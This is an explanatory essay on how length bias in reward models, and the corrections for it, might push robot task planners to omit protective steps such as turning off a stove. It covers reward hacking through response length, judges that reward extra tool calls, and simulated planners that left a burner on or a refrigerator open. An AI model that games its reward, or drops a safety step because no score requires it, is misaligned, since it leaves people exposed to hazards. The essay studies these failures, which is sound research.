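# Length pressure in preference training and missing protective steps in robot plans

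## Why brevity might remove a protective step from a robot's plan

A household robot that takes orders in ordinary language must turn each order into a sequence of actions. Researchers now often use a language model for this, or a vision-language model that also takes in images. A model used this way is called a planner. Developers train such models partly on judgments of which of two answers is better. Those judgments tend to favour long answers, so developers have added corrections that push the models back towards brevity. They designed these corrections for prose, but the corrections might also teach planners to leave out actions that keep a home safe but that no test of success requires.

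Take the task of cooking noodles. Its goal condition, the formal test of the final state that decides whether the task counts as done, is that cooked noodles are in a bowl on the table. Eight actions are enough:

1. fill pot
2. place pot on stove
3. turn on stove
4. wait for boil
5. add noodles
6. wait until cooked
7. pour into bowl
8. place bowl on table

A ninth action, turning off the stove, is a protective step, meaning that it removes a hazard but the goal condition doesn't require it. A robot that omits this step gets the same score and leaves a burner on. A human cook would probably turn off the stove before pouring, but the order doesn't affect the score.

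The task is a common example, but the goal condition here is simplified. BEHAVIOR, a library of 1,000 household activities for simulated robots, includes a formal version of the task, *cook_noodles-0*. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a safety test for household planners, uses the same dish and the same stove. A goal condition in BEHAVIOR consists of predicates, which are statements about the scene that can be true or false. These must be true before the task counts as complete.

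Real goal conditions can leave out just as much as the simplified one. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), an evaluation of OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller, prints BEHAVIOR's condition for cooking bacon. The condition requires all the bacon to be cooked and the refrigerator to be open, but it doesn't require the stove to be off. Burnt bacon passes too, because "cooked" stays true once the bacon's temperature has crossed a threshold. The simulator tests the condition at every step and the episode ends in success as soon as it holds, so a planner that leaves turning off the stove until last never does it.

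The same researchers sketch a different kind of test. For the request "make breakfast", their example specification includes a rule that a burner with nothing on it must be off within two minutes. Scoring plans against a rule like that would make turning off the stove a requirement.

### From a language model to a planner

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) used a language model to plan household tasks without further training. They gave it one example task with its steps, then the name of a new task, and the model wrote the steps for the new task. Many of these steps made sense to people but matched no command in VirtualHome, the study's household simulator. So a second, smaller model replaced each step with the closest of 47,522 permitted actions, and the replacement was added to the prompt before the first model wrote the next step.

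In the simplest version of the method, the researchers sampled several complete plans and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word). Without averaging, shorter plans would have an advantage regardless of their content, because log-probabilities are never above zero and adding a token can never raise their sum.

Huang and colleagues also measured plan length across 88 tasks. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 wrote 4.2 steps on average. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, wrote 9.7, about the same as people did. Ten raters judged whether each plan would complete its task, and on average accepted 29% of the GPT-2 plans and 78% of the GPT-3 plans. Small models often produced short plans by skipping common-sense actions or by rephrasing the task. For "Go to sleep", the whole plan was "Go to bed". Some raters still marked such plans correct,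 and Huang and colleagues suspect that the raters had also overlooked the missing actions.

The experiment did not train models to be brief, so it shows that weak models can shorten plans without such training. The raters' oversights are more worrying for preference training, because someone who overlooks a missing action when judging one plan may well overlook it when comparing two.

Newer planners watch the scene and revise their plans as they go. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents Google's July 2026 model for robots as an advance in understanding video and coordinating tools. GPT-6 Astra can send movement commands itself or review movements that a faster low-level controller proposes.

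### How preferences train a model

Preference training starts from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. A model answers the prompt twice, and a person picks the better answer. For a planner, the prompt could be "cook noodles" and the two answers could be the eight-action plan and the nine-action plan.

A reward model turns many such pairs into a score. The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also use. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

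P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. To fit a reward model, developers work backwards from the choices. They adjust its parameters to minimise the average of

−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

where σ is the logistic function, which converts a difference in scores into a probability. The loss is small when the model gives the winner a clearly higher score.

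The formula does not account for why a person chose a plan. If raters pick the eight-action plan in six comparisons out of ten, its best-fitting score is about 0.41 higher than the other plan's, whether they liked a tidy list or never thought about the burner.

Reinforcement learning then puts the score to use. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A second term keeps the model close to where it started, so training maximises

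average r(x, y) − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution. The ideal trained model gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For the two noodle plans, that means

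new odds of nine actions against eight = old odds × exp[(r(nine) − r(eight)) / β]

If the two plans score the same, their relative odds don't change, so the lack of a reward for turning off the stove is not enough to remove the step. The longer plan has to score lower, and then even a small difference can have a large effect. With β at 0.1, a deficit of 0.3 cuts the longer plan's odds relative to the shorter one by a factor of about 20.

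Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution so that an answer's score becomes β × log(new probability / old probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that needs only the language model and a frozen copy of its starting point:

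−log σ(β log[π(winner) / π_ref(winner)] − β log[π(loser) / π_ref(loser)])

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, and π_ref is the probability under the frozen copy. Each update raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, with most weight on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

Suppose the winner is the eight-action plan and the loser is the same plan with "turn off stove" added at the end. The first eight actions are identical, so their contributions to the update cancel. The pair therefore trains only the choice between stopping and going on to the stove once the bowl is on the table. Most pairs differ in more ways than this. Standard DPO compares whole answers, and Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that a single mistake in a long chain of reasoning therefore counts against the whole chain.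 In the same way, "turn off stove" could become less likely because it was part of a plan that lost for another reason.

### Two kinds of length and two routes to an omission

For a planner, length can mean output length or plan length. Output length is the number of tokens the model writes, including its reasoning trace (the text it produces while working towards an answer). Plan length is the number of actions. A response with a page of reasoning and eight actions has a longer output but a shorter plan than one with no reasoning and nine actions.

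*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a robot model that writes a lot of text between receiving an instruction and moving. When asked to sort clothes, it writes thoughts such as moving the gripper left, closer to the clothes, and then translates them into actions. The model made more progress on multi-step tasks with this thinking switched on. Removing the written thoughts would make the output much shorter without necessarily removing any action from the plan.

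Which part of the output a model shortens depends on whether it loses reward for each token or each action. "Turn off stove" is a few tokens long, while a reasoning trace can run to hundreds, so a model penalized per token saves far more by trimming the trace than by dropping the ninth action. If the penalty is per action, dropping the ninth action clearly reduces it, and the length of the trace has no effect.

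Training that favors short plans can remove a protective step in two ways. First, it can cut the action itself. The model may have detected that the burner is on but left out a ninth action, turning it off, because plans that stop at eight actions have scored better. Second, it can cut the reasoning in which the model would have detected the burner, so turning it off never comes up. A reasoning trace that mentions the burner, followed by a plan that leaves it on, would point to the first explanation. A short trace that doesn't mention the burner fits the second, but it also fits a model that would have missed the hazard however long its reasoning was.

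Some evidence suggests that a robot model's reasoning can be shortened too much. *Fast-ThinkAct* (2026) describes a method that compacts this reasoning into a small number of latent steps, which are internal states that stand in for written text. In its tests, a single step limited the model's capacity to reason, and six steps worked best. The paper suggests that 30 or 100 steps may have added redundant or noisy information. The tests measured performance, not hazards, so they support only the first stage of the second route.

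Long reasoning can also be dangerous in a kitchen. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes GPT-6 Astra watching an egg cook in a simulated apartment where the clock keeps running while the model thinks. The model correctly decided to turn the burner off once the egg had set, but the decision took 8 seconds. The burner went off about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and by then the egg had charred. On a real humanoid robot, the model spent about 90% of each run deliberating. Developers therefore have a good reason to want shorter reasoning from planners, and faster decisions would make the kitchen safer in cases like the egg.

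### The claim in four links

The claim that length corrections make planners drop protective steps needs four things to be true:

1. Training contains a pressure towards brevity.
2. The pressure reaches plans as well as prose.
3. It falls on protective steps, because nothing rewards them.
4. The effect is large beside other causes of the same omission.

The pressure towards brevity is the easiest to explain. Xiao and colleagues list response length among the shortcuts that models exploit to gain reward without meeting the real objective. Developers who want to close that shortcut have to reduce the reward for length, and an overcorrection penalizes it.

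It is harder to establish whether the pressure towards brevity affects plans. Preference training can change how a model plans. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents*, trained models on pairs of safe and unsafe action sequences with a loss built on the Bradley-Terry model. But their pairs favoured safety, and they trained on plans directly. A habit of brevity learned from chat answers would have to carry over to lists of actions, and a model could plausibly learn to write fewer paragraphs but still include a step for turning off the stove in its plans.

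*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives a theorem that supports the idea that protective steps are neglected because nothing rewards them. In the theorem, an agent divides limited resources among several things people care about, but the score it maximises rises with only some of them. If the optimisation converges, everything outside the score ends up at its lowest possible value, because any resources still spent there could have raised the score. In the noodle task, the score doesn't include a safe burner.

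The theorem assumes limited resources, however. Turning off the stove takes nothing away from making the noodles unless extra actions or tokens are penalised, which is the same condition the odds formula gave. The theorem also assumes full optimisation, whereas the KL term in preference training keeps the model near its starting point. If the starting model nearly always turns the stove off, weak length pressure may not change that.

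The size of the effect depends on what else could produce the same eight-action plan, and there are at least three rival causes:

- The planner does not notice the hazard; when Lu and colleagues listed the safety conditions in the prompt, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-pro met over 90% of those that their actions triggered.
- The demonstrations stop at the goal, so a planner that learned by imitation has never seen what a person does with the stove afterwards.
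- The planner reads the instruction literally, and "cook noodles" contains no request to turn anything off.

A single omission rarely shows what caused it. In the same simulated apartment, GPT-6 Astra opened the refrigerator to put milk away, turned to carrying fruit to the table, and left the door open from 300 to 765 seconds into the run. The researchers explain that the model attends to the object in hand and loses track of the rest of the home. Imitation is a less likely cause because the model had no demonstrations of the task to copy. But a literal reading of the request would also leave the door open, and a habit of brevity from earlier training might too. Telling these causes apart would require training two copies of one planner, one with length pressure and one without, and counting the protective steps in each copy's plans. No known experiment has made that comparison.

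## Reward models that score longer answers higher

In its early years, preference training made language models write more, not less. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of its apparent benefit came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models in three settings:

- WebGPT: human raters compared long answers to open questions (19,600 examples).
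- Stack: users of Stack Exchange voted on answers to technical questions, and the answer with more upvotes counted as the better one (100,000 pairs).
- RLCD: a language model wrote both answers in each pair, for instance under an instruction to be unhelpful in the one that was meant to lose (40,000 pairs).

In each setting, the researchers fitted a reward model to the pairs, then trained the language model against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Both rewards and answer length rose. The extra length could have been a side effect of better answers, so the researchers sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bucket. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers, and called the result the non-length reward gain. This gain would be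 zero if training had only moved answers from low-scoring, shorter buckets to high-scoring, longer ones.

| Setting | Mean length before training (tokens) | Mean length after PPO (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Same share with a stronger KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

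The 2% figure for WebGPT is probably too low, because training lengthened those answers so much that few length buckets held answers from both before and after training. The run with a stronger KL term lengthened them less and gave a fairer comparison, but about 85% of the gain still came from length. Stack differs partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length when training began, so there was little left to gain by writing more.

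Singhal and colleagues then threw out the reward model and rewarded length alone. An answer's score was

1 − |length / L − 1|

which is highest when the answer has exactly the target length L (156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD). Nothing in this reward depends on what the answer contains. Yet a simulated panel of language-model annotators preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Training with the learned reward models had achieved 58%, 58% and 63%.

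Any length bias among the annotators explains the results only in part. When the researchers sampled eight WebGPT answers at a time from the starting model and kept the longest, those answers won only 48% of comparisons, even though they averaged 141 tokens and the length-trained model's averaged 118. The researchers suspect that the KL term discouraged repetitive filler, so the length-trained model had to be more descriptive to make its answers longer. Rewarding length can therefore add real content, which in a plan might include useful steps.

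### Where the bias comes from

The researchers tried to stop answers from getting longer during reinforcement learning, for example by strengthening the KL term or leaving out very long answers. Many of these changes shortened the output, but every run that trained successfully still produced longer answers than the starting model. This suggested that the reward models were the main source of the bias. When a reward model scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD, where 1 would mean that the score rose in a straight line with length.

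The preference data favoured longer answers much less strongly than the reward models did. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs through training to find out how this slight preference led to a strong correlation between length and reward. The reward models' predictions remained uncertain for most pairs. The few confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, even when that was wrong. Balancing the data by length almost removed the correlation on Stack but lowered the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 61.9%. On RLCD the correlation barely changed.

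Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found the same pattern with different data. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless pairs, in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. When they used it to score 4,000 outputs from a language model, longer outputs tended to score higher. Shen and colleagues treat length as a confounding factor. If annotators lean towards longer answers, a reward model can predict many of their choices without learning what made an answer helpful.

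### Length or information

Annotators may have good reasons to prefer longer answers. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length matters mainly because longer answers usually contain more information. They split the quality that wins a comparison into two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate with conditional entropy, a statistical measure of how much the answer adds given the question. They assume that quality rises with the sum of the two.

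In one test, GPT-4 answered 805 instructions in several styles and then judged each version against its ordinary answers, so a 50% win rate would be a draw. Answers pasted three times, which added length but no information, won less than half the time. Wordy answers full of unrelated detail also lost more often than they won. Answers won 66% of comparisons when GPT-4 was asked for detail, but only 16% when it was asked to be concise. The benefit had a limit, as answers averaging 708 words won 71% of comparisons and those averaging 913 words won 67%.

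Human raters agreed with the ranking and rated concise answers even lower than GPT-4 did. In a study with 25 participants, detailed answers won 62% of comparisons and concise ones won 11%.

Hu and colleagues also scored the concise, original and detailed answers with ten widely used reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest scores and the concise ones the lowest, with averages of 4.09 for detailed, 3.23 for original and 1.16 for concise. These averages mix models with different scales, but for nine of the ten, the score dropped more from original to concise than it rose from original to detailed. This matters for planners because the concise prompt asked for only the most crucial points, and a plan shortened that way could easily lose the step that turns off the stove.

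The test can't show how much of the difference was a mistake, because the detailed answers may have been better. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, raise this as a limitation of their own attempt to remove length bias. People often rate a thorough explanation above a brief, vague one, and some ask for detail, so the correct correlation between length and preference may not be zero.

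Their measurements show a real error alongside the reasonable preference. On held-out pairs, an ordinary reward model trained from Qwen2.5-7B matched people's choices 81% of the time when they had chosen the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they had chosen the shorter one. A version built on Gemma2-9B scored 81% and 48%, the second slightly worse than chance. A taste for useful detail can explain why people chose the longer answer in 58% of the pairs, but it can't justify scoring the longer answer higher when people had chosen the shorter one.

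### What the bias does to a ninth action

The nine-action noodle plan, which turns off the stove, is longer and contains more information than the eight-action plan, so a reward model that responds to either length or information should tend to score it higher. Zhao and colleagues found that the reward for chat answers rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, sometimes dipping slightly. Both noodle plans are well under 100 tokens. If the same pattern holds for plans, they fall in the range where a few extra words raise the reward most.

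If the ninth action, turning off the stove, adds 0.05 to the score and β is 0.1, the formula for preference training multiplies the odds of the longer plan by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. Training on an uncorrected reward model would then make the planner more likely to turn off the stove. Raw length bias therefore can't explain why a planner trained this way would leave out a protective step.

This doesn't make length bias a safety feature, because a planner could earn the same extra reward by wiping the table, or by writing a longer explanation and leaving the plan unchanged. If the developer sets a hard limit on output, a long explanation may also use up the tokens before the model reaches the last action. In that case the limit cuts off the step, and length bias contributes only by lengthening the explanation.

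Any training pressure to cut a protective step has to come from a correction for length or from some other reward, such as one for finishing in fewer actions. A length correction usually estimates how much an extra token raises the score on average and subtracts that amount. Part of that average increase is bias toward length, and part is reward for content that people valued. A protective step that raters overlook receives only the increase from bias, but the correction subtracts both parts, so including the step lowers the score.

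In an invented example, each extra token adds 0.01 to the score on average, of which 0.004 is bias and 0.006 reflects useful content. A five-token step that nobody notices adds 0.02, and a correction based on that average subtracts 0.05. The longer plan then scores 0.03 lower than the plan without the step, which cuts its odds by about a quarter at the same β. A correction that is the right size for answers in general is too large for this step. A step that raters do notice could still raise the score after the correction, so whether raters notice burner steps matters as much as the size of the correction.

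### Newer reward models

The early studies describe reward models from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since tried to remove the bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them close to the best available. For each school maths problem, they prepared an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length and a wordy version of the correct answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the wordy versions 477. A reward model without length bias should score the wordy version above the incorrect answer as often as it does the shorter one.

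| Reward model | Picks the correct answer when it is concise | Picks the correct answer when it is wordy | Correlation of score with length on RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |

The oldest model, DeBERTa, has the well-known bias toward longer answers. It couldn't tell correct from incorrect answers of similar length, but it usually picked the correct answer when that answer was nearly three times as long. The four newer models tend to favor shorter answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for instance, lost 25 percentage points of accuracy when the correct answer was wordy, because it often scored a shorter, wrong answer higher. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers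 had curated to remove the bias toward longer answers.

All five correlations in the last column are positive, but they don't necessarily contradict this. RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, covers many kinds of prompts, and the correlation mixes them together without holding quality equal. Long answers may score higher there because they are better, or because some prompts tend to get both longer answers and higher scores. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the absolute correlation between score and length averaged only 0.10. Singhal and colleagues had found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 with a similar method, though with different prompts and models.

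This is fairly direct evidence for the first link in the claim, that training contains a pressure towards brevity. In at least one controlled test, current reward models penalise wordiness even before a developer adds a separate length penalty. The test is weaker evidence about plans, because it compared a solution with a much longer explanation of the same solution, and most of the added words weren't needed, whereas a step such as "Turn off stove" adds only three words and changes what the robot does.

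A separate length penalty can also make the content of answers worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B and subtracted points for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter as intended, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

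### Judging actions instead of prose

A model that scores longer chat answers higher might not do the same for longer lists of actions. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this with Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark for models that judge the work of software agents. It contains 1,171 pairs of trajectories. Each trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including the agent's messages, its calls to tools such as search or databases, and what the tools returned. The model being tested is given the request and the available tools, and has to pick the better attempt in each pair.

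The pairs fall into four families:

- complex planning (484 pairs)
- recovery from tool errors (361)
- requests for which no available tool is useful or the necessary tool is missing (275)
- requests that the agent should refuse (51)

About 70% of the trajectories came from ordinary runs by several language models. The researchers made the rest by introducing faults, such as an unnecessary tool call or a forgotten budget limit. A panel of language models scored the trajectories to decide which one in each pair was better. Two people then independently judged 291 of the pairs and agreed with each other well beyond chance (Cohen's kappa was between 0.71 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

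The researchers also controlled for length when they matched the pairs. In the family where tools don't help, the better trajectories averaged 1,363 tokens and the worse ones 1,358, so a judge would gain little by choosing the longer one. This family was difficult for the 21 judges and reward models in the study, whose accuracy ranged from 50.5%, about the same as guessing, to 75.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 reached 69.7%.

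Wang and colleagues examined the errors and found that judges often penalised efficient, direct answers and rewarded unnecessary tool calls. They call this "Effort Bias" and suggest that the judges had learned to treat more tool use as more helpful. It looks like the action-level counterpart of length bias in prose. A judge with this bias should not penalise a ninth action in the noodle plan and might reward the extra effort.

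Wang and colleagues describe this mistake but don't report how often judges made it. The rate can't be calculated from the accuracy figures, because the same family also includes agents that invent results or refuse harmless requests. The agents also use only software tools, so none of the trajectories involves a robot or a stove. *BabelJudge* (2026) sets out a more direct test, in which researchers add redundant, repeated steps to a good trajectory and count how often a judge picks the padded version. Researchers could repeat the test with "turn off stove" as the added step. If judges picked the longer plan equally often in both runs, they would be responding to its length rather than to whether the stove was turned off.

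Judges' preferences can affect what agents do. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had an agent make four attempts at each task in a tool-use test and let a judge choose one. With Qwen-Plus as the judge, the agent's score rose from 48.7 to 55.1. If a judge selected plans this way, its bias for or against extra actions could make the chosen plans longer or shorter.

The instructions for scoring complex planning in Plan-RewardBench do contain some pressure towards fewer actions. They penalize redundant calls, but only when the agent repeats a call to the same tool with effectively the same parameters after an earlier call has already supplied the information. Repeats after an error or at the user's request don't count. Turning off the stove once is clearly not redundant under this definition. Checking the burner again before leaving the kitchen is less clear, because a judge might count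 the second identical call as redundant even though someone could have turned the burner back on in between.

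## AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate and length-corrected reward models

Developers correct for length when they rank finished models as well as when they train them. An early example is AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chat models. In its 2024 version, a model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also a version of GPT-4. The win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model. Because the judge favoured long answers, a developer could raise a model's score by making its answers longer. AlpacaEval's developers therefore added a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

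The calculation has three steps:

1. Record the judge's preference for each instruction and the lengths of the two answers.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the preference:

   log-odds of a win = (θ_model − θ_baseline) + φ × d + (ψ_model − ψ_baseline) × γ_instruction

3. Set d to zero, recompute the probability of a win for every instruction, and average the results.

The θ terms represent the general strength of the two models. The length difference d is rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, and φ is the effect of that difference on the judge. The last term accounts for differences in instruction difficulty (γ), which may affect one model more than the other (ψ). Setting d to zero removes the length term and leaves the other two unchanged.

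The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. The developers also tested the same model with an ordinary prompt, with an instruction to be concise and with an instruction to be verbose. The correction reduced the spread of the three win rates, measured as a normalised standard deviation, from 26% to 10%.

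Controlling for length changed some models' win rates a lot. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places in the ranking. A model built on Mistral, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. This reduced the gap between the two from 19 points to almost zero.

The developers also tried to game their own correction. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but a simple version of the regression raised it to 25.9% because it attributed the losses to shortness. Limiting the size of φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. A length correction can therefore raise the score of an answer that is short because it lacks content.

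### When the extra length is a warning

Suppose a model's log-odds of winning are 0.8, which is a 69% win rate. If the regression attributes 0.5 of this to length, the remaining 0.3 gives a corrected win rate of 57%. This correction is right if the extra length is padding.

Now suppose that 0.2 of the 0.5 attributed to length came from a warning about leaving a hot pan unattended, which the judge valued. A correction that removed only the bias would leave a total of 0.5, or a 62% win rate. The regression still gives 57%, because its inputs are the models, the instruction and the lengths, not the content of the extra words.

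Statisticians would call length a mediator here, a variable through which one thing affects another. A model that gives more warnings writes longer answers, and the added length affects the judge's verdict. Holding length fixed removes the part of the warnings' effect that comes through length, whether or not it was deserved. AlpacaEval's developers acknowledge that they simplify by assuming people want to compare models as if their answers were equally long. This comparison is awkward for the two noodle plans, because the nine-action plan can only be as short as the other if it drops an action or describes some actions more briefly.

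If a short warning changes the judge's preference far more than its length would predict, most of the benefit should remain in the model's strength term. Content is most at risk of losing credit when it affects the judge's preference no more than ordinary text of the same length would, as with a burner step that the judge overlooks.

Hu and colleagues instead control for length with AdapAlpaca, a version of the test that compares each answer with a reference answer from the same length range. A useful warning can help an answer win, because the reference answer is about as long and may contain something less useful in place of the warning.

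### What current evaluations do about length

AlpacaEval's 2024 leaderboard is out of date, but its approach is still in use. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe a similar correction for human votes in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They added four features to the Bradley-Terry regression that ranks the models: answer length, headers, bold text and lists. Length had the largest effect. They divide the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so 20 extra tokens matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between 500 and 520. A three-word step would therefore count for more in a bare list of actions than in a plan with a page of explanation.

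Li and colleagues warn that their analysis doesn't account for a real link between length and quality. Their example is a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better.

Arena, as the site is now called, publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it made the ranking without style control the default for search in August 2025, after finding that style affected search answers differently from ordinary chat. This difference is a reason to doubt that a correction fitted to chat would suit robot plans. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another ranking based on human votes, which controls for length, formatting and loading time.

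OpenAI also adjusts for length when scoring medical advice, where leaving out a warning could harm someone. HealthBench scores answers to health questions against a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers may contain valuable information but also have more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI ran several models at different verbosity settings to estimate how much length raised the score. It now subtracts points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. The rate is 2.99 points on the main test, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus.

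At the rate for HealthBench Hard, adding a 100-character warning lowers an answer's score by about 0.8 points. The warning may earn more than that if it meets a criterion in the rubric, but if the rubric doesn't mention it, the answer scores higher without it. A protective step in a robot plan also earns nothing when no goal condition requires it, although most goal conditions don't penalize extra actions.

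The adjustment can change how models compare. Before adjustment, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 50.8 on the main HealthBench test, and GPT-5.3 Instant, whose answers were about 480 characters shorter, scored 47.9. After adjustment, both scored 49.6. OpenAI publishes both sets of scores and the average lengths, so readers can see how much the adjustment changed each score.

The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model from another developer, applies the same formula to HealthBench Hard. After adjustment, KMed-31B scored 25.25 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.21. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700, which implies unadjusted scores of roughly 42 and 39. The adjustment therefore turned KMed-31B's slight lead into a 16-point deficit. The formula counts only the length of the final answer, so any pressure from it would fall on what the model tells the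 user and not directly on its reasoning trace.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many requests have no correct length until someone specifies one. Its benchmark, AlpacaEval-LI, adds a word limit to 802 of AlpacaEval's instructions. Each limit is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and an answer over the limit loses automatically. An April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49% of the time, compared with 7% for the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

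The same researchers built training pairs with length limits. When people had preferred the longer of two answers, the researchers made two copies of the pair. The first had a limit that both answers met, and it kept the original winner. The second had a limit between the two lengths, so the shorter answer became the winner. A planner trained this way on noodle plans would learn to drop the stove step when someone asks for at most eight actions, but it would have no such reason to drop the step when nobody sets a limit.

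### How a score becomes a training pressure

Developers can test several versions of a model on a leaderboard and release the one with the highest score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores on Arena. If warnings don't raise the score, this kind of selection can favour a version that leaves them out, even when no training run penalised them.

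Developers can also tune a model for the test. In April 2025, Arena's operators said that Meta had entered a Llama 4 model customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Together, the two cases show that developers select and tune models for leaderboard scores, so a flaw in the correction could affect the models people use. Neither case shows that a length-controlled score removed useful content.

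The most direct route is to put the correction into the reward model. Training then uses the corrected score for every answer. The nine-action plan becomes less likely if the correction subtracts more from its score than the stove step added.

### Calibrating scores after the fact

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) correct scores for length without retraining the reward model. They treat each score as the sum of the answer's true quality and a bias that depends only on its length. To estimate the bias for an answer of 1,000 characters, they fit a regression to the scores of other answers, giving the most weight to those closest to 1,000 characters. They then subtract the predicted score from the actual one, which leaves how much better or worse the answer scored than others of about the same length.

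The method assumes that true quality is unrelated to length on average. If longer cooking plans are usually safer because more of them turn off the stove, the subtraction removes credit for that safety too. Huang and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail for some kinds of prompt. They add a setting that adjusts the strength of the correction, but a developer has to know in advance which prompts need a different strength.

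They tested the method on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs covering chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The best version applied a fixed penalty per character and then the regression. It raised the average score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points.

Part of that gain may come from how RewardBench is built. Always choosing the shorter answer gets 60% of its pairs right, and 90% in the hard chat category, so a reward model can improve its score just by favouring short answers. The best results came from a correction 1.4 times as strong as the one that removed the correlation between score and length. This stronger correction makes reward models prefer shorter answers on average, which helps on RewardBench but could be wrong for a robot plan.

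Safety makes up a quarter of the RewardBench score, but the safety pairs mostly test whether a reward model prefers a refusal when a request is harmful. They provide little evidence about how the model scores a useful warning inside a helpful answer, and RewardBench contains no household plans.

Huang and colleagues then used the calibrated scores for training. They took five answers to each of about 60,000 instructions, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and trained two language models on the pairs with DPO. They repeated this with two reward models.

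| Language model | Average length before DPO (characters) | After DPO with original scores | After DPO with calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1,967 | 2,404 and 2,438 | 1,867 and 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,521 | 2,365 and 2,106 | 1,798 and 1,780 |

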